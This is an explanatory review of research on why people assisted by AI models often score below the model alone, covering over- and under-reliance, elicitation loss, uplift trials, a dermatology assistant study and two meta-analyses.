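# How users' misjudgement of AI answers holds back AI-assisted performance

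## What it means for a person with a model to do worse than the model alone

People who use an AI model to help with a task often do it worse than the model does alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually wide gap in a trial from the Oxford Internet Institute, run in the late summer and autumn of 2024. The researchers gave ten descriptions of a patient's symptoms to three large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Working directly from the descriptions, the models named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the British public who discussed the same cases with the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A control group without the models, most of whom searched the internet or relied on what they already knew, did better than the people who used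 them.

The 94.9% is a *model-alone score*, which measures how well a model does a task without a person involved. The 34.5% is an *assisted score*, which measures how well people do the same task when they can use the model. An assisted score below the model-alone score is *assisted underperformance*. *Uplift* instead measures how much better people do with the model than with ordinary resources such as internet search. For the Oxford participants, uplift in naming conditions was negative.

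### Two errors of trust

Misplaced trust accounts for part of such gaps and takes two opposite forms. *Over-reliance* means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. For example, a home cook asks a chatbot to convert 180 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, gets 320 instead of 356, and takes a half-raw cake out of the oven. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring a model's output when it is right. Someone who has always believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia asks a chatbot, reads "Canberra", assumes the answer is a mistake and writes Sydney on the quiz sheet. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, defines both terms in much the same way and notes that under-reliance can do as much harm, although researchers have paid it less attention.

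Both errors are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude, and the two don't always match. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, however much or little they trust it. Professional training offers limited protection. One of their examples is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had made up.

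The concepts predate chatbots and come from research on autopilots, alarms and other industrial automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two errors, in terms engineers still use: *misuse* for over-reliance on automation and *disuse* for neglecting it. They traced much disuse to false alarms. When designers forget how rare a fault is, they build an alarm that mostly goes off for nothing, and operators learn to ignore it. By 2001 a US Army Research Laboratory report, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues' *A Framework of Automation Use*, treated it as established that operators often do both. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, collected cases of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while some paper-mill operators refused automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee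 and See's remedy was calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. They also called for *resolution*, meaning that trust should rise and fall with the system's capability. A person who trusts a chatbot equally on famous battles and on drug doses may have the right amount of trust on average, but too little on the battles and too much on the doses.

### Three yardsticks

Whether assisted work falls short depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a person alone answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and a model alone answers 80. Both are right on 50 questions, only the model on 30, only the person on 10, and neither on the last 10. With the model's help, the person answers 75 correctly. That is 15 more than the person alone and 5 fewer than the model alone. It is also 15 fewer than the 90 the person would get by always knowing whether to go with their own answer or the model's.

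People can't always know whether to believe themselves or the model, because they don't see the answer key. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets a more modest ceiling for the combination. The ceiling is the expected score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first judgement and the model's recommendation, and uses everything they reveal about which answer is more likely to be right. In the example, it is between 80 and 90, depending on how informative that information is. The paper sets the bar for successful teamwork at the score of the better of the two working alone, which here is the model's 80.

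People and AI together can do better than the AI alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers and an AI system judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the individual workers on 75.1%. The researchers then kept the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and used the workers' majority verdict on the 280 sentences where it was low. On those 280, the workers' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so using the workers' verdicts raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the workers judging those 280 sentences could also see the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict. The researchers used a fixed rule to choose whose verdict to accept on each sentence, a choice that people find difficult.

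A loss is also avoidable in theory. In the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a decision-maker who optimally weighs their own information and the AI's advice never does worse for having the advice, since they can always ignore it. Any loss must then come from how people use the advice. The proof assumes that the person receives the advice, which a conversation with a chatbot does not guarantee.

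One study can show both that people do better with a model than without one and that they do worse than the model alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments were about four times as accurate with language models as with the internet only. The models alone often scored higher than the people using them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that, on average across a large pool of experiments, people with generative AI did better than people without it but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger.

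Many studies compare people using AI only with people working without it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, of which 121 reported benefits by their own measures. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, 36 also gave a score for the AI alone. For the other 31, readers cannot tell whether clinicians using AI did worse than the AI alone.

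Which error seems responsible for a team's shortfall also depends on the benchmark. Guo and colleagues describe an apparent contradiction in earlier experiments. Teams that beat the person alone but trail the model seem to have trusted the model too little. Yet when researchers count errors case by case, they find that most of the lost points come from accepting wrong advice. Both can be true, because the model alone would have made those accepted mistakes too. They explain why the team falls short of the best combination of person and model, but not why it falls short of the model alone.

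Another weakness of case-by-case counting is that it judges decisions in hindsight. If a weather forecast is right nine days in ten, following it is sensible, yet following it on the tenth day still counts as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues prefer to look at all the cases where person and model disagree, and to ask whether the person sided with the model more or less often than the ideal decision-maker would have. This is a better test of judgement, but it is harder to apply because it requires an estimate of what the ideal decision-maker would do, while the usual count needs only the right answers.

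### Other ways to lose the model's skill

A person using a model has to consult it, give it the information it needs, understand its answer, decide whether to believe that answer, and then do something with it. Errors of trust occur only at the fourth step, but failures at any step can lower performance. A low assisted score alone does not show which steps failed.

Some people never ask the model for an answer. Lee and See note that operators may trust an automated system and intend to use it, but still leave it off because they have no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. Others stay away because of algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to use a system that can set in after they have seen it make a mistake. Not asking is similar to under-reliance, except that the person never receives an answer to reject.

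Other users never get the model's best answer, for example because they leave out facts, and the performance lost this way is called *elicitation loss*. In 16 of the 30 Oxford conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. A patient typing into a chat window has to guess which symptoms matter, without a doctor who knows what to ask next. Zhang and colleagues think elicitation loss also explains the gap in their biology study. This is plausible, but the gap alone is not enough to show it, because a novice who received an excellent answer and doubted it would get the same score.

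A user can also take the wrong answer from a reply that contains the right one. Suppose a chatbot lists four possible causes of a headache, with the dangerous one third, and the user remembers the first. Bean and colleagues found that participants often left relevant conditions out of their written answers even though those conditions had come up in the conversations. Participants may have misread, disbelieved or forgotten them, and the transcripts don't fully show which.

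Finally, a person may believe correct advice but be unable to carry it out. Much laboratory work, like folding egg whites, takes a skill that written instructions alone don't provide. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) identifies the interaction between AI, people and equipment as a likely source of problems. In *Long-Form Tasks*, a report from the British government's AI Security Institute, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink expect a major bottleneck in working out why an experiment has failed, a kind of trial and error that written tests leave out. Model-alone scores are also hard to interpret for hands-on tasks. A chatbot can write a protocol but can't perform the experiment, so the comparison is between a written plan and a laboratory result.

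Experimenters can design studies to prevent most of these losses. If every participant commits to an answer and is then shown the model's answer, no one can fail to consult the model or ask it a poor question, and most of the remaining loss comes from trusting its answer too much or too little. Guo and colleagues base their framework on roughly this arrangement. Trials with open-ended chat are closer to ordinary use, but they combine all the causes in a single number.

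### Human uplift studies

A *human uplift study* measures how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task, relative to a control group without it. Most are randomised controlled trials, which assign access to the model by chance. An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people at student level. Within each group, it assigned some to use only the internet and others to use the internet and its GPT-4 model for tasks involved in creating a biological threat. Anthropic has run trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, with or without its Claude models.

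Companies and governments run uplift studies because the danger from an untrained person with bad intentions depends on the assisted score. Benchmarks are cheaper, but evaluators put a fixed set of test questions straight to the model, so the result is a model-alone score. Pencharz and colleagues argue that a model can do well on knowledge questions without being much good at guiding someone through an experiment, and they call uplift studies the gold standard for testing this. If most of a model's skill doesn't reach the user, an alarming benchmark result exaggerates what that user could do. Zhang and colleagues note that benchmarks can also understate what a user could do, since a determined person can question several models for hours and refine a plan, while a benchmark usually allows one attempt per question. They also report that the uplift Anthropic saw in its own trials was one factor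 in its decision to place Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety designation.

An uplift study compares people who have a model with a control group who have the internet. To learn whether people with the model did worse than the model alone, researchers must also run the model on the task by itself. Organisations also disagree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research institute RAND uses the word for any improvement in human performance from AI, the UK institute uses it for help to people who intend harm, and OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, uses it for changes between versions of a model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call "human uplift" a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

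Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run such studies or were running one. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed were at least partly about misuse. No one can recruit real attackers for these, so researchers use students and professionals, who have different motives and constraints. One interviewee complained that people confuse how well users manage with a model today and how well they would manage after a few years of practice. Another expected a complete newcomer to generative AI to show little uplift at first and perhaps a good deal after six months of learning to use it. If that is right, some of the shortfall in today's trials is temporary. Elicitation loss is the part most likely to shrink, because people learn to ask good questions by using chatbots for any purpose. That practice is less likely to help them recognise a wrong answer in virology, which takes some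 knowledge of the subject.

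## How errors of trust add up to a shortfall

Researchers can calculate how much misjudged answers lower performance if they have people answer a question alone, see a model's answer, and then give a final answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses this sequence to define two rates. The *adoption rate*, which the paper calls relative AI reliance (RAIR), is how often people switched to the model's answer when they were initially wrong and the model was right. The *resistance rate*, which it calls relative self-reliance (RSR), is how often people kept their own answer when they were initially right and the model was wrong. Someone who judged every answer correctly would score 100% on both.

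Neither rate includes cases where the person and the model agree from the start. If a quiz player writes "Canberra", sees that the chatbot gives the same answer and keeps it, nobody can tell whether the chatbot influenced the player.

With these rates, the gap between the assisted score and the model-alone score is:

assisted score − model-alone score = (resistance rate × share of cases where only the person is right) − ((1 − adoption rate) × share of cases where only the model is right) − (share of cases where both were right and the person lost the right answer) + (share of cases where both were wrong and the person found the right answer)

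The first term is what the person gains by correcting the model's mistakes, and the second is what they lose by rejecting its correct answers. The last two cover less common events, such as when the person abandons an answer that the model had just confirmed.

In the earlier example of 100 questions, the person and the model are both right on 50, only the model on 30, only the person on 10 and neither on 10. The person could reach 75 correct answers with the model's help by adopting 20 of the 30 answers that only the model had right and keeping 5 of the 10 that only they had right. Compared with the model alone, which gets 80 right, the pair loses the 10 correct answers the person rejected and gains the 5 the person kept, so it finishes 5 points lower.

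### What each error costs

The person in the example also accepted five wrong answers in place of right ones. Accepting a wrong answer can't by itself put the pair below the model, since the model made the same mistake. Someone who accepted every answer would match the model's 80.

People who use a model score lower than the model alone because of under-reliance, which means rejecting its right answers. Over-reliance, or accepting its wrong answers, lowers their score relative to the person alone and to the best combination of the two. It affects the comparison with the model only indirectly, because each mistake they fail to correct is a missed chance to make up for a right answer they rejected.

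Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use a simpler count that doesn't require the person to answer first, which can help because people may cling to an answer they have committed to. When there are only two options, the pair's accuracy minus the model's equals the share of answers the person rightly overrode minus the share they wrongly overrode. A person therefore improves on the model only if more than half of their overrides are right. If a model is 90% accurate, anyone who accepts fewer than 80% of its answers will do worse than the model, however good their judgement, because they override more than 20% of its answers when only 10% are wrong.

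Researchers don't all use the same names for these outcomes, so the counts behind a label are more informative than the label. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, includes one scheme in which switching from a wrong answer to the model's right one is called "beneficial over-reliance".

### More than one answer

The rule that accepting a wrong answer can't put the pair below the model holds for one question and one piece of advice, but fails when people have several answers to choose from. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a trivia tournament in which teams of experienced players gave an answer, saw answers from two AI systems, and then settled on a final one. When one system repeated the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. When they failed,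 they over-relied on one system and under-relied on the other in the same decision, and did worse on that question than the system they ignored. A single chatbot that lists four possible diagnoses creates the same difficulty.

The tournament also shows that the formula's last term can matter. Teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither they nor the AI systems had it at first. Schemmer and colleagues regard such cases as collaboration and leave them out of their measures of reliance.

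In an open conversation, users can also cause wrong answers by leaving out information. Suppose a chatbot identifies meningitis when it gets a full description of a patient, including a stiff neck. A user who forgets to mention the neck is told it is a migraine and believes it. This user has over-relied on a wrong answer and done worse than the model did on the full description. The formula still works if the model's score is the accuracy of the answers the user received. Comparing the user with the benchmark then also requires subtracting the elicitation loss, which is the model's accuracy on the benchmark minus its accuracy in the conversation.

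### The CORA study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report enough detail in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to fill in the whole formula. They built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question, and shows the passages it used. Its answers came from Llama 4 Scout, a language model from Meta that anyone can download.

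Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries took part, 20 of them with at least ten years of experience after their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in all. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, and marked whether each source supported that answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer, and they never learned whether CORA had been right.

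The physicians were right in 521 of 736 decisions unaided (70.8%) and in 608 with CORA (82.6%). Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. The paper doesn't directly give CORA's own score on these decisions, but its other counts are enough to calculate it. Only CORA was right in 171 decisions, and only the unaided physician was right in 48. Both were therefore right in 521 − 48 = 473, so CORA was right in 473 + 171 = 644, or 87.5%.

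| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Cases | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
| Neither right | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

The adoption rate was 64.3% (110 of 171), and the resistance rate was 64.6% (31 of 48). CORA alone got 644 cases right. Relative to that, the physicians gained 31 cases by resisting wrong answers, but lost 61 by refusing right ones and 6 by abandoning an answer that CORA had confirmed. They therefore got 644 + 31 − 61 − 6 = 608 cases right, which is 36 cases or 4.9 percentage points below CORA alone.

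Other figures in the paper fit this calculation. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions, and the accuracy figures for that subset imply that CORA answered 168 correctly, again 87.5%. It scored 86.4% on the larger pool from which the researchers drew their questions. Chanda and colleagues also state that the assisted physicians did not exceed CORA's own accuracy.

The physicians would have scored 692 if they had always sided with whichever answer was right. Of the 84 cases they missed, they rejected a right answer from CORA in 61 and gave up their own right answer when CORA was wrong in 17. Without those 17 mistakes they would have scored 625, still less than CORA. The 17 also matter because, in a clinic, they would be patients whom a physician would have diagnosed or treated correctly without the assistant.

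There was no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about each question twice. This probably contributed little, because in the 44 cases where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, no physician found the right answer on reflection, although these may have been the hardest questions. The study also used only the 45% of the original questions for which CORA's search had passed an automatic check for sufficient source material, so CORA could be less accurate on whatever a physician might ask.

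### Why one cue changes both rates

When physicians judged that at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted right advice more often but resisted wrong advice less often. They adopted right advice in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) with a source they judged supportive and in 17 of 50 (34.0%) without one. They resisted wrong advice in 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) with such a source and in 23 of 25 (92.0%) without one.

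A convincing source could cause both changes by raising the physician's belief in CORA's answer. The physician doesn't know whether that answer is right, so the stronger belief leads them to correct a mistake when it is right and give up a right answer when it is wrong. A source can be about the right disease and drug and still not establish what the answer claims. A confidence score or a heatmap on a scan can also have both effects.

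A cue like this improves decisions only to the extent that it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. The sources were somewhat informative. When only one of CORA and the physician was right, it was CORA 84% of the time if the physician found a source supportive and 67% of the time otherwise. The physicians reacted far more strongly than that difference justified. Assuming that everyone who gave up a right answer moved to CORA's, they switched in 75% of the cases with a supportive source and 25% of those without.

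The 92% resistance rate therefore makes physicians' judgement look better than it was. When they found nothing in CORA's sources to support its answer, physicians correctly resisted 23 wrong answers but also refused 33 right ones. They would have got ten more cases right by accepting CORA's answer every time.

The groups in these comparisons are small, with resistance rates based on 23 and 25 decisions (95% confidence intervals of 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%). The comparisons are also observational, because the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously, despite repeated instructions to judge the two separately. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the sources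 independently.

### How much to defer, and when

Someone who knows a model's average accuracy and accepts its answers at that rate can still do worse than if they accepted all of them, because the result also depends on which answers they accept. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. A person who accepts seven of its ten answers and reverses the other three can get anywhere from 40% to 100% of the questions right. If they choose the seven at random, they can expect to get 58% right, compared with 70% if they accepted every answer.

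Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, to separate *discrimination* from *response bias*. Discrimination is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Response bias is the general tendency to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality. In their model, people who are about as accurate as the AI do best with no bias, while people who are less accurate than the AI do better if they lean towards accepting its advice.

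An invented example shows why. A student and a chatbot disagree on 40 history questions, and one of the two is right each time. The student finds 60% of the chatbot's wrong answers suspicious, but also 20% of its right ones. The table compares the student's score on these questions with the chatbot's, first for a chatbot that is right on 20 of the 40 and then for one that is right on 35.

| What the student does | Chatbot right on 20, student on 20 | Chatbot right on 35, student on 5 |
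|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 20 − 20 = 0 | 5 − 35 = −30 |
| Rejects only suspicious answers | 12 − 4 = +8 | 3 − 7 = −4 |
| Accepts every answer | 0 | 0 |

The student is equally good at spotting mistakes in both columns, but the stronger chatbot makes so few that most of the answers the student doubts are right. The student is three times as likely to doubt a wrong answer as a right one, so acting on that doubt helps only while the chatbot is right less than three times as often as the student when they disagree. The CORA physicians were in a similar position to the student with the stronger chatbot. When only one of them was right, it was CORA 3.6 times as often as the physician, but the physicians were only 1.8 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. To beat CORA, they needed to be better at spotting its mistakes, because trusting it more could at best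 have brought them level with it.

This also means the same behaviour can look sensible in one experiment and harmful in another. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI that was normally 86% accurate, but chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Participants who saw its verdicts without explanations adopted right advice 30% of the time and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time. They scored 53.9%, slightly above the AI's 50%. If the AI had performed at its normal accuracy, the same two rates would have left them about 21 points below it, assuming their own accuracy stayed the same and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's.

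People seem to lean towards rejecting AI answers even when the AI is better than they are. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own right answer 80% of the time. The AI was right more often than it was wrong in these disagreements, and applying the formula to those averages puts people roughly 3.5 points below it.

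The remedy depends on which weakness is responsible. In one of the ten sets, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so accepting more of its answers would have helped a great deal, even without judging them any better. In another, people were 88% accurate at telling whether book reviews were positive and the AI was 84% accurate. They were already about as willing to accept advice as they should have been, and could improve greatly only by getting better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

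Guo and colleagues measure the two weaknesses in points lost. They compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the same share of the AI's answers but chooses perfectly which ones. The gap between them is *discrimination loss*, and the loss from accepting too many or too few answers is *reliance loss*. They applied this to an earlier experiment with questions from the American law school admission test, where people had accepted the AI's answers too often. Accepting the right number would have gained people very little, because nearly all the loss came from choosing the wrong ones to accept.

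In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how much more accurate people using language models would be if their trust were better calibrated. They reanalysed an experiment in which online workers answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an answer from one of two models. Workers with the stronger model, GPT-4o, scored 85.1%, while the model alone scored 88.4%. These workers followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. The researchers then simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, based on the worker's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on that question over repeated attempts. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and scored 87.7%. Workers could not have applied this rule themselves, because they saw only one of the model's answers to each question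 and had no record of its past attempts.

With the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers' ability to read the model's reasoning and judge whether it made sense, which the rule could not do. That ability improves discrimination, and it depends on the reader and the subject. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if people can't tell a model's mistakes from its right answers at all, they should always follow either their own judgement or the model, whichever is more accurate on average.

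Spotting a mistake also doesn't improve performance unless the person can replace it with the right answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes an experiment on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence in its answers. People adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

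## What the pooled experiments show

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) averages the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of them used AI that classifies or predicts rather than AI that generates text. It includes only experiments that scored the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues released a second meta-analysis, AutoAnalysis, which covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first.

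The experiments measured different outcomes, such as accuracy, speed and writing quality, so both analyses convert the results to a common scale called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

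| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Comparisons with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average g (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Comparisons with the better of person and AI | 370 | 171 |
| Average g (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both pooled analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. That shortfall looks larger in the 2026 analysis, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that it may not have grown.

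The averages of −0.23 and −0.35 compare pairs with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In some experiments that was the person, so these figures don't measure how far pairs fall short of the AI. When Vaccaro and colleagues compared the pairs in the 2024 pool with the AI alone, the pairs did slightly better (g = 0.30), though the confidence interval just includes zero. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, pairs beat the AI in 165 comparisons and did worse in 150.

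### Who was stronger alone

That near-even split combines two different groups. In 249 of the 370 comparisons from 2024, the AI was stronger than the person, and the pairs performed well below the AI alone (g = −0.54). In the other 121, the person was stronger, and the pairs outperformed the person alone (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who gave people an AI that was 73% accurate on two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. When identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

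Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Another possibility is that people move only part of the way from their own answers towards the AI's. A small improvement on their own score is enough to beat both that score and the AI's if they were already better than the AI, but not if the AI was far ahead. The 2024 figures also fit this explanation. People gained more from a stronger AI (g = 0.74 over working alone) than from a weaker one (0.40), but not enough to match the stronger AI.

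*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) draws a third explanation from seven clinical case studies. People who work with a much stronger AI can fall into a "dominance trap", in which they stop correcting its mistakes. This could explain why a person and an AI together fail to beat the AI alone, but not why they do worse than it, which happens mainly because people reject right answers.

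In the 2026 pool, too, people gained a lot from AI that was stronger than they were and much less from AI that was weaker. If the 2024 pattern also holds for newer systems, better models will raise people's scores but also increase the number of tasks on which people score below the model.

### Tasks, division of labour and explanations

The 2024 analysis also separated decision tasks, in which people choose between options or give a number, from creation tasks, in which they produce open-ended work such as text or images. Pairs showed losses on decision tasks (g = −0.27) and seemed to show gains on creation tasks (g = 0.19). The estimate for creation tasks is based on only 34 comparisons, and the true effect could be zero, but the difference between the two task types is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work lets a person supply the idea while the AI fills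 in routine parts.

Some of that difference may come from how well people and the AI each performed alone. In the creation tasks, pairs beat the AI alone by 1.07 and people alone by only 0.52, which implies that people usually outperformed the AI. In the 2026 pool, people and AI performed about equally well on creation tasks, while the AI was clearly better at decisions.

The two analyses differ more on how people and AI share the work. In 2024 only three experiments had divided a task between people and AI in advance, too few to show an effect. By 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues had enough experiments to find that some division of labour was associated with better results against both yardsticks. In one such arrangement, the AI handles the images on which it has higher confidence and passes the rest to a person, who then doesn't have to judge every answer the AI gives.

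In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a detectable difference. Pairs fell short of the better partner by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without them. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with AI explanations showed larger gains over people working alone, but this doesn't establish that people came any closer to the AI's own score. In the healthcare review by Strong and colleagues, 38 of the 53 studies that looked at explanations or displays of uncertainty reported that they made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. But 22 found that the format mattered, with some formats adding to mental effort or encouraging over-reliance.

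All these comparisons are between experiments that differ in many ways. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately in 2026 and did not correct for the number of tests, so they treat the results as ideas to test in controlled experiments.

In the first analysis, the average loss was 0.56 in papers from 2020 and 0.47 in those from 2021, but there was none in papers from 2022 and 2023. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) noted the absence of a loss in the later years. The second analysis's −0.35 for generative AI suggests that the problem had not gone away, although that analysis pooled different systems and tasks, so its result can't be treated as a continuation of the same trend.

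### How far the averages can be trusted

The results vary widely between experiments. I², the share of the variation that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, is above 90% for every average in the table. In the 2024 analysis, the standard deviation of the true effects was about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss of 0.23. The average is therefore of little use for predicting what will happen with a particular chatbot in a particular hospital.

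The 2026 estimate of the loss also relies on few experiments. Only 54 of the 451 scored the AI alone in a way that allowed the comparison, and these may not be typical, because the AI can only be scored alone on tasks it can do entirely by itself, which rules out most physical work. Excluding the eight experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues flagged as outliers shrinks the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. The smaller loss is still statistically significant, so the evidence that a loss exists is stronger than the evidence for its size.

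AI agents did nearly all the work of the second analysis. They screened 15,495 records, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the remaining papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 checked another 30. The Claude agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, where it disagreed only when it couldn't get the full text. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. That is reassuring, but a check of 30 papers could miss such errors even if as many as one paper in ten contained them. Models from different companies can also make the same mistake, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge.

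Both analyses included only peer-reviewed papers in English, excluding preprints and technical reports. Peer review filters out some poor studies, but it takes time, so the pooled experiments tend to test older models than people now use. The restriction also leaves out trials that AI companies publish only on their own websites. Selective publication may also have inflated the gain over people alone. In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Neither analysis found clear evidence of this for the loss.

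Even a perfect average would not show how much of the shortfall came from over-reliance, under-reliance or elicitation loss. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 pool, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, so errors of trust had ample opportunity to affect the results. Experiments with generative AI more often involve open conversation, where elicitation loss can be large. Separating the causes requires the case-by-case counts used in the shortfall formula.

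### Which error of trust is more common

Most systematic reviews don't settle whether people trust AI too much or too little, because they don't compare the two. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed research on automation bias, which they define as a tendency to over-rely, so under-reliance was outside their subject. Raees, Khan and colleagues, in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, name over-reliance as the critical concern in recent experiments and criticise the field for neglecting realistic decisions. Of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 13 reported a measure of over-reliance and 8 a measure of under-reliance, but these counts don't show which error people made more often.

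*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) is a theoretical paper with two experiments, on valuing houses and classifying images. Its discussion of earlier work covers both people who are biased against AI and people who follow it when it is wrong, but it doesn't provide a ranking either.

In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, the AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. With an adoption rate of 34% and a resistance rate of 80%, people turned down a right answer in about 14% of all cases and gave up their own right answer in under 3%. By this rough count, under-reliance was about five times as common as over-reliance.

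Under-reliance's lead nearly disappears under a broader definition of over-reliance. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases, so in roughly 10% of all cases the person had made the same mistake before seeing its answer. A person who then kept that answer also accepted a wrong output. Counting these cases, as older studies usually do, raises over-reliance to about 13%, almost level with under-reliance. The adoption and resistance rates leave them out.

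The ranking also depends on whether researchers count errors or calculate error rates. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants wrongly overrode it in 20.8% of all trials and rightly overrode it in 9.7%, which left them about 11 points less accurate than the AI. They accepted its wrong advice in 15.3% of trials, so under-reliance was the more frequent error. But they rejected only 28% of the right advice and accepted 61% of the wrong advice, which means they were much more likely to err when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

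This is why planted errors can reverse the answer. If participants had kept the same two rates while the AI's accuracy changed, the errors would have been distributed as follows:

| AI's accuracy | Trials with right advice rejected | Trials with wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 31% |
| 75% (as in the experiment) | 21% | 15% |
| 90% | 25% | 6% |

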